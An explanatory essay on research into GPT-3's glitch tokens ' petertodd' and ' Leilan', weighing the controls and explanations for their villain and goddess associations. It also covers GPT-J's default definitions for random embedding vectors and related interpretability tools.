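| The Bible | Satan, 75 | Judas Iscariot, 22 | Melchizedek |
| *The Lord of the Rings* | Sauron, 78 | Gollum, 71 | not given |
| *Harry Potter* | Voldemort, 89 | Dumbledore, 25 | Snape |
| *Star Wars* | Darth Sidious, 93 | Jar Jar Binks, 40 | C-3PO |
| *Star Trek* | Q, 131 | The Borg, 11 | Data |
| *Doctor Who* | The Master, 151 | The Doctor, 55 | not given |
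| Shakespeare | Iago, 78 | Macbeth, 20 | Prospero |
| Hindu deities | Shiva, 58 | Vishnu, 48 | not given |
| Tarot cards | The Tower, 142 | The Devil, 35 | The Hermit |

Satan, the Devil, Lucifer and the Antichrist, counted under their various names, make up 112 of the 250 Bible answers, or 45%. Chance variation is not a serious problem with samples of this size. A count of 75 out of 250 has a standard error of about 7, so repeating the experiment would usually give between 61 and 89. Among comic-book characters, the most common answer was Ultron, a malevolent robot from Marvel comics, with 53, although the printed counts for that setting add up to 273 instead of 250.

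The pattern is weaker where a setting has no obvious villain. For Hindu deities, the answers split fairly evenly among Shiva, Vishnu and Brahma, the three best-known candidates. Watkins thinks The Master scored so highly because *Doctor Who* has one clear hero and one clear opponent.

The 30% figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. Some of the files that Watkins saved contain controls with randomly selected tokens, but the post gives no counts for the same question asked about other names. The figure would be impressive if davinci-instruct-beta chose Satan for 5% of unfamiliar names, but less so if it chose him for 25%.

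The results from different settings also don't independently confirm each other. If the model was treating " petertodd" as the word "antagonist", every question became a request for the character most closely related to "antagonist". Satan, Voldemort and The Master would then be sensible answers, and that one substitution would explain the entire table. A simple test would be to put "antagonist" into the same prompts and compare the counts, but the post doesn't report one.

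### Poems about somebody else

When Watkins asked davinci-instruct-beta for poems about " petertodd", many were about death, war or despair. Fewer were affectionate, and some were about cryptocurrency. Watkins saved 400 of the poems unedited but did not publish a count by mood. Almost 20% of 250 completions of one story prompt, "This is the tale of petertodd and", involved someone trying to rule or destroy the world, though the prompt mentions neither.

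text-davinci-003 behaved differently. Asked for a poem about " petertodd", it usually announced a poem about another name and then wrote one. Watkins ran one version of the request 2,000 times at temperature 0.7 and counted the names that appeared.

| Name | Poems mentioning it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| " Leilan" | 1,042 | 52% |
| " Pyrrha" | 488 | 24% |
| " Skydragon" | 485 | 24% |
| " Tsukuyomi" | 168 | 8% |
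| " petertodd" | 12 | 0.6% |
| " Ultron" | 7 | 0.4% |

The post gives the share for " petertodd" as 6%, but 12 out of 2,000 is 0.6%. The counts add up to more than 2,000 because some poems contain several of the names. A poem announced as being about Skydragon could turn out to be about Leilan.

" Leilan", " Skydragon" and " Tsukuyomi" entered the vocabulary through text about *Puzzle & Dragons*. " Pyrrha" probably comes from Pyrrha Nikos, a character in the animated web series *RWBY*. So the model had replaced one odd token with a small group of others, all names from games or cartoons.

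Watkins returned to these substitutions shortly before OpenAI shut GPT-3 down. *′ petertodd’’s last stand* (2024) describes a much larger set of prompts, combining 96 ways of asking with 48 kinds of text, from haiku and psalms to customer complaints and dad jokes. Some requests were friendly, some were threatening, and one asked for help with evil plans for world domination. All 4,608 prompts ended just before the assistant would name its subject, and Watkins recorded the five highest-scoring tokens to come next.

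OpenAI's interface showed only the top five scores, so Watkins could not calculate true probabilities. Instead, Watkins applied the softmax to those five alone:

qᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σ exp(ℓⱼ), with the sum over the top five tokens

The score q equals the token's true probability divided by the combined probability of the top five tokens. If " Leilan" has a probability of 12% and the top five together have 50%, then q is 0.24. Watkins compared some of these scores with 1,000 completions at temperature 1 and found that the true probabilities were generally about half as large as the scores.

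" Skydragon" and " Leilan" had nearly equal average scores of 0.2215 and 0.2168, and their true probabilities were perhaps 11% each. " Pyrrha" came third with 0.1096. The model was more confident when it chose " Leilan", whose 100 highest scores were between 0.687 and 0.902, compared with 0.504 to 0.615 for " Skydragon".

The kind of request affected which name the model chose. According to Watkins, a request for a beautiful psalm typically led to " Leilan", a futuristic blurb to " Skydragon", and a warning written to assist with world domination to " Ultron". But the same few names kept coming back across very different requests, so something about the token limited the choice to that small group.

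Watkins also asked text-davinci-003 for poems about invented names, without keeping counts. The model wrote about those names as requested. Male-sounding names usually got verses about courage, female-sounding names got verses about beauty, and the rest got verses about mystery. So the change of subject was peculiar to " petertodd", but the content of the poems was less unusual, since a poem praising Leilan's beauty is close to what the model wrote about any female-sounding name.

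It is still unclear why the substitutes were other rare tokens. Watkins notes that many glitch tokens caused at least one of the models to output one of several other glitch tokens. As with " newcom", the model may have been copying a token it could not identify. If rare tokens have similar output vectors, names that appeared a few times in training would be more likely outputs than names that never appeared. Nobody outside OpenAI could check this without the vectors.

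### " Leilan" as a mother goddess

In *Puzzle & Dragons*, Leilan is a winged female fighter with flaming swords. Her element is fire, and she is classed as both a dragon and a god. The game has hardly any story, and no traditional mythology has a goddess called Leilan.

Watkins gave the models the opening "Leilan is the archetype of" and counted how many of 500 completions, at temperature 0.7, mentioned each theme.

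| Theme | davinci | davinci-instruct-beta | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goddess | 43% | 67% | 93% |
| Motherhood | 32% | 58% | 66% |
| Fertility | 8% | 16% | 87% |
| Mesopotamia | 6% | 1% | 87% |
| War | 15% | 6% | 26% |
| Love | 5% | 6% | 15% |
| The Moon | 3% | 10% | 8% |

All three models wrote about a goddess. This is more informative than agreement between davinci and davinci-instruct-beta alone would be, because text-davinci-003 had a different base. However, the word "archetype" may have contributed, since it is closely associated with the psychologist Carl Jung, whose best-known archetypes include the Great Mother. The models might often write about a mother goddess when a female-sounding name follows that word, and *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon* gives no figures for other names in the same sentence.

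The link to Mesopotamia is harder to explain this way. Tell Leilan, in north-eastern Syria, is the archaeological site of an ancient Mesopotamian city. In text about the site, GPT-3 would normally receive the second word of the name as the token " Leilan". For centuries, people in the region worshipped Inanna, also known as Ishtar, a goddess of love and war. At temperature 0, text-davinci-003 described Leilan as the patron goddess of Uruk, which was Inanna's position. It seems quite likely that GPT-3's training data included text about the site and that the model filled in the rest from what it had learned about the region's religion.

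The details don't always fit. Other completions described Leilan as the patron goddess of Tyre, whose actual patron was the god Melqart. In poems, she was very often a Moon goddess, although the Moon hardly appears in the table. Watkins attributes the lunar theme to Inanna, but Inanna was associated with Venus, and the Mesopotamian moon deity was male. The Moon may be a common subject for poems about goddesses. The name also resembles Leila, which comes from the Arabic word for night.

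Instruction tuning tends to concentrate a model's answers on a few outputs, as it did with "disperse" and "distribute". It could have turned a weak association in the base model into text-davinci-003's standard answer, so the 87% for Mesopotamia does not mean that text-davinci-003 was trained on more archaeology than the others. Figures for code-davinci-002, the base of text-davinci-003, would have settled the matter, but the post has none.

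### The experiments with controls

The best-controlled results concern the association between " petertodd" and artificial intelligence. Watkins noticed that text-davinci-003 often connected the two. It wrote cheerful haiku about Ultron, and when asked for something reassuring about " petertodd", it sometimes described a powerful AI system called Proteus. Watkins then repeated the questions with "petertogg", an invented name that differs from "petertodd" by two letters, and " gmaxwell", a glitch token from the username of another Bitcoin developer.

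| Prompt | " petertodd" | "petertogg" | " gmaxwell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something reassuring about the name | about 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Crossing the name with language | about 35% | about 4% | 6% |
| Letting the name steer human civilisation | almost 60% | about 4% | about 4% |

The figures show the percentage of completions that mention AI. In the last row, almost a quarter of the completions for " petertodd" also mention Ultron, while none for the other two names do.

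An odds ratio shows the size of the difference. In the second row, the odds of a mention are 0.35/0.65 = 0.54 for " petertodd" and 0.04/0.96 = 0.042 for "petertogg", so the ratio is about 13. Against " gmaxwell" it is about 8. If these figures come from 250 completions per name, which was the usual number, the counts are roughly 88 and 10, and the standard error of the logarithm of the first ratio is

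√(1/88 + 1/162 + 1/10 + 1/240) ≈ 0.35

This gives a 95% confidence interval from about 6.5 to 26, so chance is not a reasonable explanation for the difference.

The "petertogg" control uses the same question and a nearly identical name, so neither the wording nor a strange name is enough to make the model bring up AI. The " gmaxwell" control makes it unlikely that a Bitcoin username is enough, or that every rare token has this effect.

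" gmaxwell" is a single token, but GPT-3 apparently recognised it, since many of its completions were about cryptocurrency and technology. That makes it a poor stand-in for tokens the model could not identify. "petertogg" is a poor one too, because it is not a single token and the model reads it as several familiar pieces. Testing a dozen unrecognisable glitch tokens in the same prompts would have shown whether text-davinci-003 usually answered with AI when it could not identify a word in the question. This is plausible for a prompt that introduces an AI assistant or asks what could steer civilisation, because the model tended to replace such words with whatever suited the sentence.

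Another result makes that control more important. When text-davinci-003 was asked what kind of technology it would associate with " Leilan", 62% of 250 completions mentioned AI, while only 3.2% of davinci-instruct-beta's completions mentioned AI or robotics. The question asks for a technology and had no control, so the 62% may be weak evidence about " Leilan". It is still possible that text-davinci-003 connected many unfamiliar tokens with AI.

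ChatGPT once wrote a poem about itself when asked for one about " petertodd". Watkins first suspected that it had read the token as an empty space, but ruled this out. Several similar-looking strings also failed to produce poems about ChatGPT. These checks support the same conclusion as the table but are less informative, because the post gives no counts.

The controls covered only AI, so they do not test whether " petertodd" produces villains more often than other tokens do, though the most famous claims about it concern villains. Running the Bible question with " gmaxwell" as a control would have been particularly useful.

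### From anti-hero to hero

At temperature 0, davinci and davinci-instruct-beta completed "petertodd is the archetype of" with an anti-hero, while text-davinci-003 completed it with a hero. text-davinci-003 also answered the character questions more often with wise or solitary figures, such as Melchizedek and the Hermit, than with villains.

Watkins attributes this reversal to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward a model for outputs that people prefer. In his account, this training turned an unpleasant character into an acceptable one and left " Leilan" alone because a loving goddess was already acceptable. This would also explain why courage and wisdom appeared so often in text-davinci-003's outputs in general.

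But the explanation treats davinci as the base of text-davinci-003. The actual base was code-davinci-002, which may have produced the hero before any human feedback. Watkins mentions that code-davinci-002 produced its own kind of strange " petertodd" completions, but gives no comparison using the same prompt. The two models that produced an anti-hero share a base, so their matching outputs are essentially one observation.

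Davinci did not always cast " petertodd" as a villain. In one story generated at temperature 0, " petertodd" saves the world. Watkins thought the model was confused about which side the character was on. That would make sense if the model associated the token with a struggle between good and evil but not with a particular side.

### Traces of real text

The least mysterious explanation is that both tokens appeared a few times in GPT-3's training data, and the model learned something true about each. Good evidence supports this for some of the associations. When Watkins asked davinci for the subject of a poem about " petertodd", its answers included "king of ethereum", "coinbase" and Paul Sztorc, a Bitcoin researcher, none of which were in the prompt. In July 2023, a prompt about " gmaxwell" and the token "reportprint" led GPT-3 to write, correctly, that " gmaxwell" had worked on Bitcoin with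 " petertodd". This was the first time Watkins had seen another glitch token lead to " petertodd".

The game and the archaeological site together can explain much of what GPT-3 wrote about " Leilan". Other characters in *Puzzle & Dragons* are named after real gods, and Watkins found two pieces of fan fiction from 2015 in which Leilan fights Satan alongside several of them. A model that had learned only that the name appears near gods, dragons and Mesopotamian ruins might well write about an ancient goddess.

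The villainous side of " petertodd" could have a similar origin. Watkins suggests that arguments over Bitcoin's technical rules made Todd a target of online hostility, and that hostile posts about him could have pushed the token's vector towards unpleasant words. This is possible, but nobody has shown that these arguments were in GPT-3's training data or counted how often the token occurred there.

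If this explanation is right, the associations should be traceable to particular documents, appear in other models trained on similar text, and be shared by tokens from the same documents. The associations with Bitcoin and Mesopotamia fit these predictions fairly well, but the association with demons so far does not. The token " gmaxwell" comes from the same small community of Bitcoin developers as " petertodd", yet Watkins reported only crypto and technology associations for it, though the prompts were not designed to bring out villains.

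### Directions for archetypes

Watkins came to favour a bolder hypothesis. According to *′ petertodd’’s last stand*, GPT-3 had learned at least two archetypes from its training text, one a mixture of Jung's Shadow and Trickster and the other the Great Mother. Each archetype would correspond to a direction in embedding space, and the vectors of " petertodd" and " Leilan" had somehow ended up close to those directions. Watkins describes the hypothesis as vague. It is partly compatible with the previous explanation, since a few hostile or mythological documents could have moved the vectors there.

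Each token seemed to add its own mood to whatever the model was writing, and the main argument for this is that the same mood appeared in so many kinds of text. When " petertodd" was in a folktale about a duck, davinci tended to bring in the Devil, torture or at least a fight. With " Leilan" in its place, a girl was more likely to find an injured duck and nurse it back to health. Prompts with both names often produced a pair of opposed gods, such as light and darkness, or siblings or lovers who had fallen out.

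This reminded Watkins of steering vectors. Alex Turner and colleagues had shown in 2023 that adding a suitable vector to GPT2-xl's internal activations could change the subject or mood of its output. The internal activation at a given position and layer is a vector h, and steering replaces it with

h′ = h + c · v

where v is a vector computed from the activations for a short text, such as the word "wedding", and c sets the strength. With the wedding vector, the model turned unrelated passages into passages about weddings.

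Putting a token such as " petertodd" in a prompt has similar results to adding a steering vector, but the procedures differ. Researchers add a steering vector to the activations in the middle of the network, and they can vary its strength or reverse its sign. A token in a prompt enters at the first layer and acts as a noun in the sentence. An ordinary word such as "tyrant" would also make a folktale about a duck darker, and nobody would need to suppose a special direction to explain that.

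Watkins also had some evidence from GPT-J, whose embeddings are public. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that look for a direction in the embeddings, could easily be trained to sort tokens by the Tarot card that GPT-4 associated with them. This shows that the embeddings contain information about such themes, but not that the model treats any one archetype as a unit, since probes can also find directions for spelling, sport, European cities and much else.

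*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) found that the directions between opposites, such as kind and cruel, in language models' token embeddings largely reduce to about three dimensions. If so, a token cannot easily move towards "cruel" without also moving on many related scales. For example, if the directions for "cruel" and "dangerous" had a cosine similarity of 0.6, a shift of 1 unit along the first would also be a shift of 0.6 units along the second. A small shift in a generally bad direction could therefore make a token seem cruel, dangerous and ugly at once, and a reader might easily take the combination for a character.

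The archetype hypothesis makes testable predictions. Moving an ordinary token's vector along the supposed direction should introduce the same figure into its completions, more strongly the further it moves, and moving it the other way should introduce the opposite figure. The direction should also exist in other models trained on similar text, even if no rare token lies near it. Testing these predictions in GPT-3 would have required its embeddings. Prompts could only test whether the figure appears when the question doesn't suggest a character. The answers to the most neutral question on record, "What can you tell me about the string", mentioned nanometres and neutrinos rather than the figure.

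### A weak signal and a suggestive prompt

The remaining explanation is that perhaps GPT-3 only weakly associated " petertodd" with something technical and bad, and the rest of the apparent meaning came from the prompts and the reader's interpretation.

Many of the prompts invited grand answers. Some of the darkest completions came from an interview with "the deity" or "the entity", and others from an opening that Watkins had built step by step. Watkins asked davinci what " petertodd" would be if it were an astronomical object, liked two lines of the answer, including one about a "self-modifying loop", and added them to the prompt for the next run, which produced far more extreme completions. By then the prompt itself was strange and menacing, and the model would probably have described any name in it the same way.

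Once the genre was set, the model could reuse familiar lines. In one of Watkins's list of memorable completions, " petertodd" "doesn't feel pity, or remorse, or fear", which is nearly word for word how a character in *The Terminator* describes the killer robot. Another completion, that it "doesn't sleep, it waits", is an old joke about the actor Chuck Norris. Both are existing lines with a new name inserted, and they reveal more about the text on films and jokes in GPT-3's training data than about the token.

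The other half of this explanation is that readers choose which outputs and connections to emphasize. Slightly different requests to repeat " petertodd" led text-davinci-003 to answer "Kurzweil", the surname of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and "Kerrigan", a character in the video game *StarCraft*. Watkins concluded that the model associated the token with ascending to godhood, but two surnames that start with K could support many other interpretations. Watkins also concluded from completions to very different prompts that the davinci models strongly associated " petertodd" with entropy, but gave no figure for how often the word appeared or how often it would appear with another name in place of " petertodd".

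If this account is right, an invented name should do almost as well as " petertodd" in the most suggestive prompts, and the theme should fade as the prompts become more neutral. Readers who weren't told which name was in the prompt should have trouble sorting the completions by name. The published controls count against the extreme version, that the token contributes nothing, because text-davinci-003's outputs for " petertodd" clearly differed from those for "petertogg". The controls are compatible with the token making a small contribution that suggestive prompts amplify.

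This currently seems the best of the three explanations for the villain, mainly because it assumes the least. It explains the link between " Leilan" and Mesopotamia less well, because the training text contains a definite source for that link and the prompt did not mention the region.

### After GPT-3

OpenAI retired all GPT-3 models on 4 January 2024, so nobody outside the company can run the missing controls. The experiments had already become difficult to repeat. In late 2023, Watkins found that davinci-instruct-beta's reply to the "immediately!" prompt began with the same three words as the original and then diverged. In early 2023, the model had responded to the token "?????-?????-" with the same insult every time, but by late 2023 it did so in about 3% of attempts and repeated the string correctly in the rest. Watkins suspected further training, though a change in OpenAI's hardware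 or software could also have changed which of several almost equally likely tokens the model chose. ChatGPT had stopped encoding " petertodd" as one token in February 2023, probably because OpenAI had switched it to a different vocabulary.

In the last weeks, Watkins automated interviews with " Leilan", in which GPT-4 played a sympathetic podcast host and GPT-3 supplied the answers, which filled more than 6,000 pages. Watkins thought the character was coherent enough to support the archetype hypothesis. The interviews are weak evidence for it, because each one began by introducing Leilan as a being who had emerged from a language model and quoting a poem about her as a goddess. When Watkins ran the same program with GPT-3.5 models, which split the name into different tokens, the character "noticeably disintegrated". This result is more interesting, but it was Watkins's impression, and the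 models differed in more than their vocabularies.

The open models GPT-2 and GPT-J share GPT-3's vocabulary, so researchers can still test the same tokens on them. In a 2023 reply to a reader, Watkins wrote that GPT-J did not seem to have GPT-3's associations with " petertodd" and that the tokens nearest to " petertodd" in embedding space were innocuous. After Watkins removed the glitch tokens that are close to everything, the token nearest to " Leilan" was " Metatron", another name from *Puzzle & Dragons*.

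Watkins made a more systematic attempt after GPT-3 was no longer available. *Exploring the petertodd / Leilan duality in GPT-2 and GPT-J* reports 250 completions for each of three prompts in GPT2-small, GPT2-xl and GPT-J, at temperature 1. The prompts asked what the "archetypes" represent, separately and as a pair. Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o summarised the results. In their summaries, " Leilan" is usually feminine, spiritual and ancient, and " petertodd" is masculine, practical and often a leader. Only GPT2-xl regularly portrayed " petertodd" as an adversary. A separate request for twenty associated words, repeated 150 times per model, produced more negative words and some that clearly referred to Bitcoin.

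The earlier impression that GPT-J had no such associations was too simple, but the new method also had problems. The prompts supplied the word "archetype", and one of them presented the names as a pair, which invites a contrast. Watkins reported no control names. The summaries were also unreliable. For GPT2-small, Claude 3 Opus assigned kings and rulers to " petertodd" and a supporting role to " Leilan", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the same completions, connected " Leilan" with kings and established authority. GPT-4o treated the data as mostly about " Leilan" and guessed that " petertodd" might be the opposite.

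Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mentioned Mesopotamia in connection with " Leilan" for both GPT2-small and GPT-J, but Claude 3 Opus did not mention it for either. GPT2-small and GPT-J had different training data from GPT-3, but any large collection of web text could include a few pages about Tell Leilan.

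## Asking GPT-J to define vectors that belong to no token

Most of the " petertodd" experiments lacked a baseline, because nobody had counted what GPT-3 wrote for a name it had learned nothing about. Researchers can construct such an input for GPT-J, whose embeddings are public. In late 2023, Watkins gave GPT-J thousands of vectors that belonged to no token and asked it to define each one. The definitions in *Mapping the semantic void* repeat a few themes, especially people who are or are not members of a group. If a model defines a rare token with the same themes, the definition isn't evidence that the model learned anything about that token.

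### From " hatred" to random vectors

Watkins came across this while studying how GPT-J spells. Linear probes can find a direction in the embeddings for each possible first letter. Watkins subtracted larger and larger multiples of the H direction from the embedding of " hatred" and asked for a definition each time. At first GPT-J defined the word as "a strong feeling of dislike or hostility". Then it gave a circular definition, and later it defined the word as a person who is not a member of a particular group. Random directions had the same effect, so spelling wasn't the cause. The vector's distance from the centroid seemed to matter instead.

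Watkins then dropped the real words and sampled non-token vectors, points in embedding space that no token occupies. (Watkins calls them nokens, a term from another LessWrong user.) The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a distance r from the centroid c.
2. Draw a random vector e of length 1 and compute x = c + r · e.
3. Put x into GPT-J's embedding table in place of a token's embedding.
4. Put that token into the gap in the prompt "A typical definition of '…' is" and let GPT-J complete it at temperature 0.

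At temperature 0, two definitions from the same prompt differ only because the vectors differ. Watkins sampled 100 vectors at each of 112 distances, each about 13% larger than the one before. That makes 11,200 definitions, although the post also mentions a total of 6,000.

| Distance from centroid | Typical definitions |
|---|---|
| 0 | "a person who is not a member of a group" |
| 0.5 | A member of a group or organisation |
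| About 1, where most real tokens lie | Still mostly group members, with some power, states of being and abilities |
| Just beyond 1 | Religious groups, royalty, exclusion, landscape features, holes; animals from about 1.2 |
| 2 to 200 | Small things, often round, flat or pointed, made of metal, cloth, stone or wood |
| Beyond 500 | A member of a group united by some common characteristic |

The themes often combine, as in "a small flat round yellowish-white piece of metal". The definitions varied most at distances of 5 to 10, well outside the region of the real tokens. At distance 1, a random vector usually got a vague definition, while a real word at the same distance got a proper one. To have a meaning, a vector therefore needs both a normal distance and a direction that GPT-J learned to use.

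### Changing the question

Watkins repeated the experiment with two other prompts, "According to the dictionary, '…' means" and a version that named the *Oxford English Dictionary*, using 50 vectors at each of 18 distances from the centroid. Definitions about group members no longer appeared near the centroid. At distance 0.1, about 90% of the definitions from the first prompt were "'to be' or 'to become'", and 95% from the second were "'to be' or 'to have'".

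The original wording seems to lead GPT-J to define a noun, while the new wordings lead it to define a verb. "A person who is a member of a group" is about as general as the definition of a noun for a person can be, and "to be" is about as general as a verb can be. So the answer GPT-J gives for vectors nearest the centroid looks like a default that depends on the prompt.

The prompt's wording mattered less at greater distances. From a distance of about 1.5 onward, some definitions matched those from the original prompt almost word for word, and definitions about holes, pieces of cloth and small round things appeared again. At a distance of 10,000, more than three quarters of the definitions for the dictionary prompt were about members of something.

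Even the difference between membership and non-membership depends on small details of the prompt. In a later experiment, Watkins changed "is" to "would be" in the prompt and used a different quotation mark, and GPT-J defined the same centroid as "a person who is a member of a group", without the earlier "not".

### The same definitions for real glitch tokens

Watkins could not put vectors into GPT-3, but could ask it to define its glitch tokens. Several answers from davinci and davinci-instruct-beta closely resemble GPT-J's definitions of random vectors.

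| Token | GPT-3's definition |
|---|---|
| " davidjl" | "A person who is not a Jew." |
| " Adinida" | "a person who is not a Christian." |
| " SolidGoldMagikarp" | "a person who is not a member of the dominant culture" |
| " guiActiveUn" | "a person who is not a member of a particular group" |
| "inventoryQuantity" | "a small, usually round, ornament, especially one on a garment" |

GPT-3's religious definition of " davidjl" contains no information about the Reddit user behind that name, because GPT-J produced the same kind of sentence for vectors that correspond to nobody. Without this baseline, someone might conclude that GPT-3 had picked up the user's religion. GPT-3 also defined "inventoryQuantity", a field in the code of online shops, as an ornament, and that definition likewise contains no information about the field.

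Watkins tested the whole set of glitch tokens but printed only eleven definitions, so it is unclear from this comparison how often GPT-3 gave such answers.

Researchers can weigh a theme in a token's definitions by dividing how often it appears there by how often it appears for random vectors in the same prompt. If 30% of the definitions mention religion in both cases, the ratio is 1, and the mentions are no evidence that the model associates the token with religion. If 10% of the token's definitions mention Bitcoin, compared with 0.1% for random vectors, the ratio is 100, and the model has very probably learned to associate the token with Bitcoin.

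The default definition can also mix with a weak signal from the token. In *Mapping the semantic void II*, Watkins moved the embeddings of ten ordinary words towards the centroid and away from it. About halfway to the centroid, GPT-J defined " Laos" as a person who is not a member of the Lao People's Revolutionary Party. The phrase "a person who is not a member of" is the default wording, but the party comes from the token. A rare token with a little training might well behave the same way, so the group the model names could be a clue to what it learned about the token.

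A definition that seems to reflect a token's meaning needs careful interpretation, because an unrelated token can produce nearly the same one. At a similar distance, GPT-J defined a vector derived from " London" as a member of the royal family of England, Scotland or Wales, and one derived from " broccoli" as "a person who is a member of the British Royal Family".

Watkins also had GPT-J define vectors at steps between one word's embedding and another's. The definition usually switched from the first word to the second about halfway, sometimes with a default definition in between. Between " purple" and " radio", for example, GPT-J defined one point as a person who is not a member of a particular group.

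### Thin shells and a single Gaussian

*Mapping the semantic void* originally described GPT-J's tokens as lying where two thin shells intersect. One shell is centered on the origin and has a radius of about 2. The other is centered on the tokens' centroid, which is 1.718 from the origin, and has a radius of about 1. Commenters pointed out that any cloud of points with normally distributed coordinates looks like this in 4,096 dimensions.

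The squared distance from a random point to the centre of the cloud is a sum of 4,096 squared coordinates. Large and small values mostly cancel out in such a long sum, so the distances are nearly equal. If the coordinates were independent and equally spread, the standard deviation of the distance would be about 1/√(2 × 4,096) = 1.1% of its mean. For GPT-J it is about 8%, so the shell is thicker than it would be under those assumptions.

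The second shell follows from the first. A random direction in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given line, so by Pythagoras a token at distance 1 from the centroid should lie √(1.718² + 1²) = 1.99 from the origin. Watkins accepted that training had not produced the shells. The objection affects only the description of the geometry, since a Gaussian cloud does not explain why GPT-J writes about royalty.

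One commenter found it more surprising that the centroid lies so far from the origin, because the average of many unrelated vectors should be short. That distance also means weight decay alone can't have put GPT-J's unused tokens near the centroid, since it pulls vectors towards the origin.

### What layer normalisation removes

Several commenters raised a more serious objection, that GPT-J never uses these vectors at their original length. Before a layer reads a vector, layer normalisation subtracts the mean μ of its coordinates and divides by their standard deviation σ:

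LN(x) = (x − μ) / σ

The model then scales and shifts the coordinates by learned amounts that are the same for every input. For x = (1, 2, 6), μ is 3 and σ is about 2.16, which gives (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39). For (10, 20, 60), μ is 30 and σ is about 21.6, which gives the same result. The layer's input therefore depends on the vector's direction but almost not at all on its length.

Moving away from the centroid still changes the vector's direction. Since e is nearly perpendicular to c, the angle between x = c + r · e and the centroid's direction is about arctan(r / 1.718), if we ignore the subtraction of the mean. The definitions of " broccoli" in *Mapping the semantic void II* show how much this change in direction explains.

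| Distance | Angle from the centroid's direction | GPT-J's definition of " broccoli" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3° | Not a member of a group |
| 0.5 | 16° | A member of one group but not of another |
| 1 (the real token) | 30° | "a vegetable with a green head and a stalk" |
| 10 | 80° | "a vegetable with a large head and a stalk" |
| 99 | 89.0° | "a vegetable with a long stem and a head of flowers" |
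| 1,000 | 89.9° | A member of a group with a common characteristic |

Normalisation fits the results in the inner half of the table well. Close to the centroid, all vectors point in nearly the same direction, so they are almost identical after normalisation and GPT-J gives its default definition. Normalisation also explains why GPT-J still recognised broccoli at 94 times the normal distance, since the vector's direction has almost stopped changing that far out.

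It doesn't explain the last row by itself. Between 99 and 1,000 the direction changes by less than one degree, yet the vegetable disappears. This is probably because each layer reads a normalised copy of the vector but adds its output to the original. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 10 turns a vector of length 99 by about 6°, but one of length 1,000 by only about 0.6°. At very large distances, the layers can hardly change what is stored at that position, so they probably can't turn the embedding into anything the rest of the model can use.

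Watkins replied with a test that involves no unusual vectors. At temperature 0, GPT-J defined the empty string, given as a pair of quotation marks with nothing between them, as "A person who is a member of a group." Watkins concluded that layer normalisation could not be central.

This is right about the content of GPT-J's default definition. GPT-J gives the same kind of definition when the word is missing, so definitions about group members don't depend on extreme inputs. But the empty string has no distance from the centroid, so the test can't show why the definitions change with distance. Normalisation is still the best available explanation for that change.

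### Imitating a dictionary

A commenter asked whether the prompt was making the concepts so basic, and suggested putting the vector into a story instead. Watkins had tried three wordings on GPT-J's random vectors, but he asked for a definition each time, and the answers read like entries in an old dictionary. One described the eldest son of "the present king, George III", though George III died in 1820. Watkins was struck by how rarely the definitions mentioned modern technology and compared them to a pre-modern worldview. A simpler explanation is that GPT-J was imitating dictionaries old enough to be out of copyright.

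If so, these results are a baseline only for definitions. They can't show what GPT-3 would write in a poem about a meaningless name, so we can't tell from them whether the villains in the " petertodd" completions were its default for such a name. Testing that would require putting random vectors in the poetry prompts.

Watkins also chose the themes after reading the outputs, by compiling lists of keywords and counting matches. Any definition that contained "member" counted as group membership, which would have included GPT-J's definition of one version of " broccoli" as "a member of the cabbage family". It would have been safer to choose the categories using half of the definitions and count matches in the other half. The counts should also be compared with those for ordinary dictionary entries, many of which begin with "a small".

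### Fifteen other models

*What's up with all the non-Mormons?* extends the experiment to fifteen other base models, from GPT2-small to Mistral 7b, with 50 random vectors at each distance. Group membership was the most common theme, and some much more specific phrases also recurred. Nine of the sixteen models, including GPT-J, defined at least one vector as "a person who is not a member of the clergy". Ten defined one as someone who does not belong to the Church of England, and eight as someone who is not a Latter-day Saint (a Mormon).

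Watkins also asked the models to define their own centroids and the empty string.

| Model | Centroid | Empty string |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-xl | Not a member of a particular group or class | Not a member of the clergy or a religious order |
| GPT-J | A member of a group | A member of a group with a common trait |
| Pythia 2.8b | "a thing that is not a thing" | Not a Latter-day Saint |
| Pythia 12b | A member of a group of people | Not a Latter-day Saint |
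| OpenLLaMa 7b-v2 | not given | Not a member of the clergy |

The base model of GPT-4 also answered "a person who is not a member of the clergy" to nearly a dozen wordings of the empty-string question at temperature 0. When the prompt included "According to my dictionary", it answered "to make a hole in something". So neither kind of definition requires an unusual vector.

EleutherAI, a research group, trained both GPT-J and the seven Pythia models on versions of the same text collection, so their results are not independent. This makes the agreement between models less surprising than it looks. The pattern also has exceptions. Far from the centroid, the two GPT-2 models and the three largest Pythia models produced nonsense instead of definitions about members of a group.

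Temperature 0 makes the specific phrases look more significant than they are. A commenter on *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* observed that each word in the phrase about Latter-day Saints is likely given the words before it, even though the whole phrase is oddly specific. Suppose a model gives each of twelve consecutive words a probability of 60%. It would write the whole phrase every time at temperature 0, but only about once in 460 attempts at temperature 1 (0.6¹² ≈ 0.2%).

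An experiment with GPT-4's base model supports this. Watkins supplied the definition up to "a person who is not a member of the Church" and sampled the rest at temperature 0.5. Over 30% of the completions named the Latter-day Saints, and almost all the others named the Church of England. Only these two continuations are common after "the Church", so the model may not particularly associate an unknown word with either church.

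Watkins does not explain the themes, but tentatively suggests that they reflect how the models organise the world. The evidence better fits the idea that a model defaults to the most common kind of definition when it cannot identify what it has to define, and then fills in likely words.

### Tools that turn internal activity into text

A definition prompt can also use a learned vector instead of a random one. Sparse autoencoders break a model's activations down into combinations of a few learned directions, called features. In 2024, researchers began to put features into prompts and ask the model what they represent, in posts such as *Self-explaining SAE features* and *Exploring SAE features in LLMs with definition trees and token lists*. A feature is only a direction, so the experimenter has to choose its length. The " broccoli" example shows that a bad choice can replace the right answer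 with the default.

Later tools train a model to translate vectors into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses two copies of a language model. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a token's embedding, as GPT-J did, and writes a description. The reconstructor predicts the activation from the description alone, and training rewards the pair when the prediction is close to the original. The method first scales all activations to the same length, which avoids the problem of extreme distances.

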